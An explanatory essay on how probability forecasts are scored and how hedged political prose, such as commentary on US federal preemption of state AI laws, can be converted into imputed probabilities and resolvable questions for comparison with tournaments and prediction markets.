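# Scoring Qualitative Political Analysis Against Probability Forecasts

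## What structural political analysis claims and how a probability forecast is scored

Structural analysis explains political outcomes by lasting forces such as incentives, institutions and the distribution of power. Political scientists, think-tank analysts and commentators present it mostly in prose, with few dates and fewer numbers. When they are unsure, they use hedges, which are words or phrases such as "likely" or "cannot be ruled out" that express uncertainty without a number. Probability forecasters address the same topics by naming an event and a deadline and stating a percentage. By the middle of the twentieth century, meteorologists had worked out how to score such percentages once the outcome was known, and psychologists and intelligence agencies later applied the method to wars, elections and legislation. Comparing the two kinds of work is harder than grading one of them, because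 someone has to infer a probability from the prose, write a question with a definite answer, score both sides and choose a fair benchmark.

### The same bill in words and in a number

Since 2025, Republicans in the US Congress have tried to preempt, or override, state laws on AI. Bullock (2025) discussed this effort in *AI Federalism* that November, when supporters wanted to attach a preemption measure to the annual defense bill. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to strip a similar provision from a budget bill. Bullock saw an opening for a bargain in which Democrats would accept some preemption in exchange for federal AI rules, but wrote, "The most likely outcome is that nothing will come of this opportunity," and added two sentences later, "Still, there's a chance."

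Manifold, a website where users write questions and bet play money on the answers, has a forecast for nearly the same event. Traders on its question *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* put the chance at 24% at one point and 38% at another. Under the question's rules, a law counts even if it preempts only some kinds of state AI regulation or only penalizes states for regulating. An executive order does not count. That clarification soon became relevant, because the Trump administration issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025.

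Bullock's wording commits its author to the claim that failure is more probable than any other outcome. But it fits a belief of 55% as well as one of 97%, and it has no deadline. If a bargain passes in 2028, Bullock can point to the word "chance". The 24% forecast has a date and a definite penalty either way, small if no law passes and large if one does. A single outcome can't refute it, since events with a 24% chance happen about a quarter of the time, so a track record requires many such forecasts. Bullock also explains at length what stands in the way of a bargain, while the Manifold price comes with no explanation.

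### What a structural analysis contains

Much of Bullock's essay describes the terms of the failed moratorium, the vote that defeated it, and the history of airline and electricity regulation, all of which a reader can check today. The essay also makes a causal claim, that a moratorium with no federal policy attached had little hope because a Senate minority can filibuster ordinary bills and Republicans therefore needed seven Democratic votes. The fate of one bill is a weak test of this claim. The bill could fail because Republicans disagreed with each other, or pass through the budget process, where the filibuster does not apply, and the causal reasoning would still be sound in both cases.

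An analyst usually derives an expected direction from the mechanism. Bullock expects preemption to remain "a hot topic in AI governance for the foreseeable future", a prediction with no deadline and no criterion for what counts as "hot". The essay also makes a conditional warning that broad preemption would do more harm than good if enacted before Congress has settled on a federal policy. If Congress never enacts such preemption, nobody will be able to observe whether it does harm.

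The only remaining prediction with a deadline is Bullock's statement that efforts to put a moratorium in the defense bill "seem unlikely to succeed". The bill's timetable sets the deadline. The prediction looked likely to prove correct eight days later, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded in Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision.

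So a scorer who grades only the claims that are ready to score would grade one sentence of Bullock's long essay. Its main thesis, that the states and the federal government should divide authority over AI step by step as the technology develops, is a recommendation and has no probability. Scorers can also exclude claims deliberately. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, extracted 237 forecast events from fourteen documents by two private intelligence publishers and the US intelligence community. Their protocol took only events forecast without conditions, so it excluded every conditional warning before scoring began.

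Some analysts use neither numbers nor hedges. For example, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published an exchange on the December order (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) in which Scott Singer judged that "Congress will remain bottlenecked, leaving states with a clear lane." Taken literally, "will" means 100%. Few analysts intend that, and deciding what number a reader should infer from such words is a separate problem.

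### The Brier score, the log score and honest numbers

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over a set of N forecasts it is the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The formula comes from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, an article from the US Weather Bureau. Brier added the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score and gives a range from 0 to 2. Some later work keeps that scale, so readers need to know which version a published score uses before they can interpret it.

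The main alternative is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With this sign, lower is again better. The two scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
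| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Raising a forecast from 90% to 99% adds 0.17 to the Brier score and doubles the log penalty if the event doesn't happen. At 100% the log penalty is infinite, so one such error permanently ruins a forecaster's record. That severity may be right for someone who studies rare catastrophes, but it is probably too harsh for grading a pundit's columns.

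Both scores are proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard definition: a rule is proper if forecasters can expect no better score from any other statement than from their true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. The algebra for the Brier score is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance and considers stating some number q. The expected score is

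0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score of 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², where lower is better. The forecaster can't change the 0.21, and the other term is zero only at q = 0.7. Exaggerating to 90% or hedging to 50% raises the expected score to 0.25, and claiming certainty that the event will happen raises it to 0.30.

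Squaring the gap between probability and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If the penalty were the gap itself, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely and announced a probability of q would expect a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4q. That penalty keeps falling until q reaches 1, so the forecaster would do best to announce 100%. Gneiting and Raftery show that the linear score for continuous quantities also rewards overstatement, though it looks sensible. Brier had worried about this problem from the start, having seen forecasters ignore a verification system or game it. Brier wrote that a forecaster would be "fooling nobody but himself" if he put down only zeros and ones under the new score without the skill to justify them.

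### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

An average score does not reveal what a forecaster did well or badly. Forecasters can be wrong in their general level of confidence, or they can fail to tell the events that will happen from those that won't, and the Brier score splits into parts that separate these faults. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the version due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

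Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To split the Brier score into calibration error, discrimination and uncertainty, one first groups the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share of all events that happened. It is subtracted because better discrimination should lower the score. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus that share, so it depends only on the events.

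Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% probability, and five occur. Each forecast scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the average is 0.29. All ten forecasts fall in one group, with a stated probability of 0.7 and an observed share of 0.5, so calibration error is 0.2² = 0.04. Discrimination is 0 because the forecaster gave every event the same probability. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total is 0.04 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone could have gotten by forecasting 50% for all ten events.

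A second forecaster puts five of the same ten events at 80% and the other five at 20%. Four of the first five occur, and one of the second five. Calibration error is 0, discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09, and the score is 0.16. Unlike the 70% forecaster, this one showed some knowledge of the individual cases.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the parts as differences between scores. The calibration error is how much the score improves when each stated probability is replaced by the share of events that actually happened in its group. Correcting the 70% forecaster's numbers to 50% improves the score from 0.29 to 0.25. Discrimination is how much the corrected forecasts then beat a constant forecast of the overall share, which in this case is zero. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistician can correct poor calibration afterwards,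 but that this correction can't add discrimination. Brier's own data include forecasts that could be corrected this way. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, rain followed only half of those in the 80 to 100% class. The forecasters were far too sure of rain, but it did fall more often when they gave it a higher probability.

That constant forecast is the base rate, or how often events of a given kind happen, and a forecaster should at least beat it. In a small example of Brier's, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on the original doubled scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster can't know the exact share in advance, so in practice would use the historical climate record. If that record had suggested 20%, the constant forecast would have scored 0.44, which is only slightly worse.

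Politics has no historical record as good as the climate record used in weather forecasting. The benchmark for an AI preemption law depends on whether one counts all bills that members introduce, all attempts to attach unrelated matter to a defense bill, or earlier efforts at AI preemption, of which there was one. The problem is worse when a set mixes different kinds of questions. Merkle and Hartman point out that a base rate for "alternative A" means little when A is a regime change in one question and a stock index value in the next.

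The difficulty of the questions matters just as much. In *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates artificial intelligence*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a binding federal AI law would be enacted before 2026. The crowd's last forecast was 1%, no such law passed, and the Brier score was 0.0001. That near-perfect score is weak evidence of insight, since anyone who assumed Congress would do nothing could have matched it. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat average scores as directly comparable only when the forecasts cover exactly the same situations.

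### How tournaments and markets arrive at a probability

In a forecasting tournament, organizers ask many people the same questions and score their answers. The best-known political example is the Aggregative Contingent Estimation program, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran for four years. As Merkle and Hartman describe it, competitors answered hundreds of questions on subjects such as elections, the Eurozone crisis and the spread of disease, and updated their forecasts daily. One question was whether China and North Korea would have a substantial military conflict during 2014. The organizers computed a Brier score for each day, averaged the days within each question, and then averaged the questions, so a question open for a week counted as much as one open for months. Public forecasting sites work more simply, with many users entering probabilities that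 the site combines into a crowd forecast.

A forecast's score depends heavily on how the question defines the outcome. Good Judgment Open, one of these sites, asked about the AI moratorium in the 2025 budget bill, and its crowd forecast stood at 3%. Under the rules, a moratorium of any duration counted, and so did one tied to federal funding. Both provisions proved useful because, according to Bullock, the moratorium shrank from ten years to five during the negotiations and became a condition of broadband money.

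A prediction market sets its prices through trading. A contract pays one dollar if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. If it sells for 87 cents, a trader who thinks the true chance is 95% expects to gain 8 cents by buying, and a trader who thinks it is 80% expects to gain by selling. Their orders move the price until neither side wants to push it further. Observers read the price as a probability. For example, News From The States' *Election betting is booming as the midterms near* (2026) reported that Kalshi, a US exchange, gave the Democratic candidate for Senate in Minnesota an 87% chance, on trading of more than $1.8 million.

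Readers have to check which event a price refers to. A Kalshi contract listed on Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* traded at 32%, but it pays out on a law restricting products that use large language models. A preemption law without such restrictions would resolve the Manifold question as yes and this one as no. Some central subjects of security analysis may soon have no price. *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the US Senate voted in November 2026 to bar contracts on war, terrorism, assassination and US military operations, though the bill had not cleared the House.

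### Accountability or false precision

Lehner and colleagues heard objections to numerical forecasts from analysts who had written forecasting documents. These analysts said that the demand for clarity would stop them from saying what they meant. A 2006 forecast by the private intelligence company Stratfor had Tehran "eventually backing down" over its nuclear program. The phrase conveys that a government accepts something worse than it wanted, and a question about whether a particular agreement was signed would not capture that. Many of the analysts also felt that a percentage misleads the reader by suggesting a precision that nobody has.

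The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades testing political experts, calls vagueness a "survival skill" that lets prominent pundits seem to take risks without specifying conditions, a time frame or a likelihood (Tetlock 2015, in *Edge Master Class 2015*). He grants that this is rational for people who have to keep an audience in a world full of surprises. Lehner and colleagues add that vagueness may also deceive the analysts themselves, since an author would probably remember "fair chance" as a low probability if the event did not happen and as a high one if it did.

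The two explanations can both be true of the same sentence. For scoring, though, the worry about precision is weaker than it sounds. If the real chance is 70% and a forecaster says 75%, the error adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected Brier score, so a forecaster can score well without knowing the probability to the percentage point. Readers may still mistake "70%" for a measurement when it is a judgment. The complaint about "backing down" is more serious because it concerns the event itself. Even a rough percentage can't be scored until somebody decides what would count as Tehran backing down.

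## Reading a probability out of hedged words

Stratfor wrote that the nuclear crisis "likely" would end with Tehran backing down. After deciding what would count as backing down, a scorer must still convert "likely" into a number, because the Brier formula requires one. The number that readers judge a text to imply is its imputed probability. It may differ from the author's belief, and two readers may impute different probabilities to the same sentence.

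### Serious possibilities and fair chances

In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the country's intelligence agencies, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members, who had all approved the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

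Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the plan's chance of success at roughly 30% but wrote that it had "a fair chance", according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). The report's author thought readers would take that to mean "not too good", but President Kennedy allegedly took it to mean something better. Stratfor's 2006 forecast for Iran used the same phrase for a cleric's prospects of joining the Assembly of Experts.

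To remedy this, Kent made a chart that matched phrases to odds. The first version, with eleven phrases, drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support, so he cut it to five. He also wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "a distinct possibility". The chart never became official. Some colleagues laughed at it, and others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought it gave language a bogus precision. Kent conceded one of their points, that many readers are poets too and will miss careful gradations of meaning.

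A survey from the same period suggests that the problem is limited to particular phrases. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what percentage each of 41 expressions conveyed, and counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. Among analysts, agreement was 90% for "probably" and 83% for "likely", but only 49% for "serious possibility". "Might" and "we believe" also fell short of consensus. Nine in ten analysts took "will" to mean 90 to 100%, so reading Singer's "Congress will remain bottlenecked" as near certainty follows normal usage.

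Lehner and colleagues cite a less reassuring result from the early 1980s, in which Ruth Beyth-Marom found that people read "likely" as anything from 0.3 to 0.8. This is compatible with Wark's finding, because Wark measured how many people gave answers close to the most common one, and Beyth-Marom's range also includes people whose answers were far from it. A panel's average for "likely" should therefore be fairly stable, but a single reader's number could be badly off.

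Context can also change the probability people read into a hedge. According to Mellers and colleagues, most people take "a good chance" of being assaulted to be more probable than "a good chance" of rain. Wark found little change when the expressions appeared in sentences from real intelligence documents, but tested only one sentence for each expression. A scorer who replaces every hedge with a number from a dictionary will probably misread some.

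### An official scale with seven terms

US intelligence agencies eventually adopted a successor to Kent's chart. It appears in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that is better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of seven terms or a listed synonym. The table compares its ranges with Kent's and with those on which Wark found a consensus.

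| Term | Kent | Wark | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 80–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 87–99% | 75–95% | 80–95% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 60–80% | 55–80% |
| Roughly even chance | 40–60% | – | 45–55% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–40% | 10–30% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | – | – | 5–20% |
| Almost no chance, remote | – | – | 1–5% |

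The official range for "likely" is close to what Wark's analysts already meant by it. The range for "unlikely" is further from their usage, since their most common answer was 20%, which is now the bottom of the range. Readers who have never seen the directive may still read "unlikely" as Wark's analysts did.

The directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Confidence describes the basis for a judgment, so one can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. In practice, analysts mix up the two. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, note that the 2017 US assessment of Russian election interference printed a scale of probability terms but used none of them in its key judgments. It gave "high" or "moderate" confidence instead, so a scorer could only guess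 at the percentages. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, the seven-term scale is cumbersome and analysts seldom consult it.

Percentages would remove the need to interpret hedged words. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried them in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to an article published by the CIA. Nearly four decades later, Directive 203 still had analysts express probabilities in words.

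### Imputing probabilities to whole documents

Stratfor's writers never adopted Directive 203, so we can't use its probability ranges to determine what they meant. Lehner and colleagues instead asked readers to infer probabilities from the text. Their inferred probability method has four steps, and one of their examples, the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, illustrates each one.

First, the researchers split the document into forecasts of single events, keeping the author's wording even where it was vague. One passage yielded the forecasts that Syria would provide a safe haven for expatriate Iraqi Baathists and that outside actors would not be "a major driver" of violence. If the document gave no time period, they set one, in this case January 2007 to mid-2009.

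Several readers then wrote down the probability that the document implied for each event, setting aside their own beliefs. For the Syrian safe haven, three readers gave 0.90, 0.95 and 0.70, which average 0.85. They disagreed more about whether Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, giving 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50. The document described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" it, which one reader can take as a forecast and another as a description of motive.

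In the third step, other people researched what had happened. These raters saw only the statement in the past tense, without the document, the readers' numbers or any sign of which way the forecast had leaned. They worked separately and chose from five answers ranging from "true" to "false", with "I don't know" in the middle. The researchers could then apply the usual accuracy measures.

Averaging the readers' probabilities before scoring favors the author. If Turkey had eliminated the safe haven, the average of 0.50 would have had a Brier score of 0.25, while the three readings scored separately would have averaged 0.277. The difference is the variance of the readers' numbers. The author of an ambiguous sentence therefore receives a smaller penalty than readers would have received, on average, for relying on it.

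Lehner and colleagues tested the method on nine Stratfor forecasts, three documents from the defense publisher Jane's and two National Intelligence Estimates. The readers were six employees of the research organization MITRE, most with years of experience in intelligence or policy. Three of them read all fourteen documents. On the 201 events for which all three gave a probability, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some readers gave consistently higher probabilities than others, with the highest average at 0.71 and the lowest at 0.62.

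When two raters both reached a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. If one rater didn't know, the other's verdict was enough. Even with this lenient rule, 50 of the 237 events had no usable outcome. Of the rest, 115 had occurred and 72 had not.

If the raters were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, a 79% agreement rate implies that each was right about 88% of the time, since 0.88² + 0.12² is about 0.79. Correcting for rater error changed the results little. The raters judged that 80.4% of the 51 events with an imputed probability of about 0.9 had occurred, and the corrected share was 84.2%.

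### Fair calibration with weak discrimination

The documents did poorly on some measures and well on others. The mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between probability and outcome, was 0.356, whereas answering 50% every time would have given 0.5. Readers imputed an average probability of 0.744 to events that occurred and 0.517 to events that did not, so they read the documents as leaning slightly, on average, toward events that never happened.

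Yet calibration was fair. Across the probability levels, the share of events that occurred differed from the imputed probability by 0.11 on average. Lehner and colleagues trace the contrast to what authors choose to write about. Authors have limited space, so they leave out near-certainties. They also prefer to describe what they expect, and often phrase an unlikely event as something that will not happen. As a result, 114 of the 187 events with known outcomes had imputed probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9. Forecasts that are all near 75% can be perfectly calibrated, but they can barely distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

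The same choice of topics inflates the absolute error. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts of 75% have an expected absolute error of 0.375, slightly more than the documents' 0.356. Stratfor's 2011 forecast for Sudan had an error of only 0.099, largely because it covered events it treated as improbable. Fourteen of its sixteen events with known outcomes did not occur, and their average imputed probability was 0.075.

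The published figures also allow a rough Brier score. Calibration error was 0.018 and discrimination was 0.066. Since 61.5% of the events occurred, uncertainty was 0.615 × 0.385, or 0.237. Adding calibration error to uncertainty and subtracting discrimination gives a score of about 0.19. A constant forecast of 61.5% would have scored 0.237, so the documents' score was about a fifth better, though the 61.5% base rate depends on which events the authors picked.

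Imputed probabilities are about as well calibrated as the numbers political experts state themselves. Lehner and colleagues compare their calibration score of 0.018 with 0.025 for the experts in Tetlock's long-running research and 0.014 for a group of intelligence analysts. This is the best evidence that imputation recovers something real. But it covers only unconditional claims, so a conditional warning like Bullock's about premature preemption would not have affected its author's score.

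The readers estimated probabilities for eleven of the documents years after the events, so knowing the outcomes could have biased their estimates. Lehner and colleagues checked this with three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 that the readers saw at the start of that year. Hindsight should have widened the gap between the average probabilities for events that occurred and events that did not, but the gap was 0.15 for comparable older documents and 0.37 for the 2011 forecasts. The result is reassuring, but the check covered only 52 events, 16 of them from the unusual Sudan forecast.

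### The alpha-pundit challenge

Tetlock's *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, from late 2015, proposed applying imputation to famous commentators before the outcomes were known. Tetlock had helped lead the Good Judgment Project, the team that won IARPA's forecasting tournament. Under the proposal, politically balanced panels would read a pundit's column and estimate the probability it implied. The project would publish the estimate and invite the pundit to correct it. Superforecasters, chosen for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments, would forecast the same events.

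One of the first four test cases was an essay by Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, who had written, "The risks tilt heavily toward inflation rates below official targets." The panel read this as 70–99%, centering on 85%. The superforecasters gave 72%. Their Brier scores would be:

| | Summers, as read (85%) | Superforecasters (72%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation stays below target | 0.0225 | 0.0784 |
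| Inflation does not stay below target | 0.7225 | 0.5184 |

Summers would win by 0.06 if the event happened and lose by 0.20 if it didn't. His expected score is better only if the true chance is above 78.5%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. One outcome would be weak evidence of who judged better, and Tetlock stressed that the comparison would need many judgments from many forecasters.

Another phrase, "distinct possibility", had a range of 20% to 80%. If the event happens, a reading of 80% scores 0.04 and a reading of 20% scores 0.64. Tetlock's rule was to take the middle of the range, here 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The rule is convenient, but it protects vague authors. A pundit who called every event a distinct possibility would always score 0.25, which is tolerable on hard questions.

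Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* describes the foundation's $500,000 grant of March 2016, which Tetlock could spend on any of his forecasting work. The pundit challenge was one of two main candidates for the money. The foundation gave a 50% chance that the challenge or something like it would convert at least five more vague predictions by the end of 2016. It has not stated the outcome on that page, and nothing from the challenge appears to have been published beyond the proposal and its four worked examples. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock’s “Making Conversations Smarter, Faster” Forecasting Project* (2017) describes funding for a different Tetlock project, on scoring the quality of people's reasoning in debates, and does not mention pundits.

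### Whether an author answers for the readers' number

Summers never wrote 85%, and a pundit with a bad imputed score can object that it reflects the panel's estimate rather than their own. The mathematics partly supports this objection. The Brier score rewards honesty because forecasters choose the number that is scored. If an author believes in a 70% chance and readers infer 85%, the author's expected score is worse by 0.15², or 0.0225, even though any fault is in the wording and not the judgment.

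Scoring the readers' interpretation is reasonable even if the writer meant a different number, because readers act on what they understand. Kennedy could not know that the Joint Chiefs meant 30%. ODNI's definition of accuracy follows the same principle, that the message a customer receives should be the one the analyst meant to send. The objection that the writer meant something else is weaker still for documents written by committees. Kent's board had no common number behind "serious possibility", so only the readers' interpretation could be scored.

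Groups of readers interpret hedged words differently. Wark found that policy officers consistently assigned lower probabilities than intelligence analysts did, so a panel of former analysts may misjudge what a text conveyed to the officials who used it. The panel's makeup matters even more when someone compares the imputed probabilities with a market price and small differences decide the result.

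Imputed scores are therefore a reasonable way to grade a document but a weaker way to rank its author's judgment. Tetlock's invitation to correct the reading makes the scores a better measure of that judgment, provided the correction comes before the outcome. But asking for a number may also change the judgment being measured. In experiments with national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, found that people became more overconfident when they put numbers on their estimates, particularly the weaker assessors. A pundit asked for a percentage might therefore give a more extreme one than the original prose implied.

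### What finer numbers add

Imputation would matter less if a few words could convey all the information in political forecasts. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions in the Good Judgment Project. They rounded each percentage to the midpoint of its range on a coarser scale and recalculated the Brier scores. They represented confidence levels ("low", "moderate", "high") as three equal ranges, and verbs such as "we assess", which indicate only that a claim is probably true, as two.

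| Scale after rounding | All forecasters, mean (median) rise in Brier score | Superforecasters, mean (median) rise |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203, seven terms | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236% (55%) |
| Two levels | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562% (142%) |

The superforecasters' percentage losses look large partly because their scores were so close to zero. A correct forecast of 99% scores 0.0001, and rounding it to 75% raises that to 0.0625, 625 times as much but still a good score. Even so, the best forecasters lost the most from rounding, which contradicts the common view that detailed percentages about world politics are just noise. The losses did not depend on extreme probabilities or on questions close to their deadlines. But the forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, so the data do not cover predictions several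 years ahead.

For the typical forecaster, seven well-defined terms preserved nearly all the accuracy. This is encouraging for anyone who imputes probabilities, but it assumes that every reader takes a word at the middle of its official range. Disagreement about what a word means can reduce accuracy much more than a coarse scale does. If an author believes 55% and writes "likely", a reader who infers the midpoint of 67.5% adds 0.016 to the expected Brier score. If the author means 67.5%, a reader who takes "likely" as 30%, the low end of Beyth-Marom's range, adds 0.14.

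### Scoring a range instead of a point

A scorer could keep the panel's range and score both ends. For Summers that gives a Brier score between 0.0001 and 0.09 if inflation stays below target, and between 0.49 and 0.98 if it doesn't. The superforecasters' score falls inside the range in both cases. If Summers's words are read as 70%, the superforecasters would beat him if inflation stayed below target and lose if it didn't, the reverse of the result at 85%. The winner therefore depends on how his sentence is read, whatever inflation does, and a scorer who used only the midpoint would miss this.

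Turning a range into a single fair score is harder. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, note that theorists had no satisfactory method for this and had proved several impossibility results. They score a range by the decision it leads to. The user of the forecast picks the action whose worst expected loss, over all probabilities in the range, is smallest. The forecast's score is the actual loss from that action.

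Suppose two officials read that a crisis is a "distinct possibility" and take it to mean a 20–80% chance. Either would lose 1 by taking a precaution. The first would lose 2 if the crisis came without it, so the worst expected loss from doing nothing is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6. This official takes the precaution, and the forecast scores 1 whether or not the crisis comes. The second would lose only 1.2 in an unprepared crisis, so the worst expected loss is 0.96, and this official does nothing. The forecast then scores 1.2 if the crisis comes and 0 if it doesn't.

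Under this approach, the range that scores best may not be calibrated, whereas a single probability scores best when it is calibrated. The method suits an agency that knows what decisions its reports will inform. A newspaper columnist has thousands of readers with different stakes, so the same phrase would score differently for each.

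## Turning a narrative into questions that can be settled

To score a phrase such as Stratfor's "backing down", someone has to turn it into a resolvable question, with a deadline and criteria clear enough that informed people would later agree on the answer. Every choice the question writer makes changes the analyst's claim, sometimes a lot.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check a question's wording with the clairvoyance test. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every future fact, including each vote, troop movement and private conversation, but has no opinions. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means.

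Bullock's prediction that preemption will remain "a hot topic" fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask how many bills, speeches and articles make a topic hot. Questions that look concrete can fail too. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether Putin and Zelensky will meet before 2026. A clairvoyant who foresaw a video call between them would have to ask whether it counted as a meeting.

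A question that passes the test can still be settled wrongly, because whoever settles it is not clairvoyant. Another question from Bosse and colleagues was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under two particular executive orders by the end of 2025. A clairvoyant could answer this easily, but the language models that had to settle it got it wrong because they didn't search the list itself, and newspapers don't report every addition.

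### From a principle to a question

The US Democracy Threat Index turns a broad thesis, that American democracy is eroding, into questions that can be settled. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists from Dartmouth College and other institutions, chose the questions. Metaculus, a website where users enter probabilities without betting money, collects the forecasts. The two launched the index on December 11, 2025. According to Metaculus's (2025) announcement of a prize pool for the index, it has 39 questions, each about an event that might happen within a two-year period, and its value is the average of their probabilities. A higher value means a greater threat to democracy. Forecasters give separate answers for 2025–2026 and 2027–2028.

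The question writer first has to choose which claim to test. One of Bright Line Watch's principles is that military leadership remains politically neutral. An analyst who thinks this neutrality is eroding might mean that the president dismisses officers for their politics, that officers campaign for candidates, or that commanders carry out partisan orders. These claims have different causes, and the question writer will be tempted to choose the one that is easiest to count. The question usually leaves out the analyst's reasoning as well, since the answer records only whether something happened.

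The writer then needs an observable sign of the claim. Bosse and colleagues instruct their model to look for a part that can stand for the whole. It can replace a question about war between China and Taiwan with one about whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, because "missile" is easier to define than "war". But the substitute would exclude a naval blockade and include a single exchange of fire that both governments quickly called off. Bright Line Watch made a less direct choice for the principle that nobody can expand executive authority beyond constitutional limits. One of its signs is whether prices on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket will both imply a chance above 20% that a major party nominates a twice-elected former president. The prices are easy to check, but they measure what traders expect rather than what a president has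 done.

Thresholds also lose information about scale. Metaculus' *Will U.S. federal military forces be deployed for non-routine domestic missions* (2025) set the bar at three or more large metropolitan areas. Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025) reported that 77% of the experts in a Bright Line Watch survey called sending the National Guard to Los Angeles a serious or extraordinary threat to democracy, but a deployment in one city leaves the Metaculus answer at no. Good Judgment Open's *In how many US states will US military personnel have been deployed* (2025) instead counted states where the governor had not agreed, included deployments of any duration and left out Washington, D.C. A numerical question avoids the cutoff and preserves the difference between three cities and fifteen. In Metaculus' *How many U.S. metro areas with more than 500k people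 will have* such deployments before November 3, 2026, the forecasters' estimate stood at five.

Bosse and colleagues tell their model to put thresholds where the outcome is most uncertain, and to rank the quality of a question above its faithfulness to the original idea. That suits a tournament, where a question with a near-certain answer can't separate good forecasters from bad ones, but it is the wrong rule for grading an analyst. Suppose an analyst predicts that unemployment will "rise sharply" from 4%, and the question writer sets the threshold at 4.3% because forecasters disagree most about whether unemployment will reach that level. The analyst could then get credit for a rise of about 0.3 percentage points, which nobody would call sharp.

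The question writer usually has to supply the deadline too, and short deadlines favor the status quo. Bosse and colleagues noticed that after a large institution announced a plan, questions about whether it would carry out the plan within three months almost always resolved as no. An analyst who correctly predicted that the European Union would adopt a policy could score badly on every such question.

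A question also needs a source that will settle it, and the source must exist by the deadline. If that source is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a question about measles cases becomes a question about the cases the agency reports. The difference is usually small, but relying on government statistics means assuming that politicians do not influence the experts who produce them, which is one of Bright Line Watch's principles.

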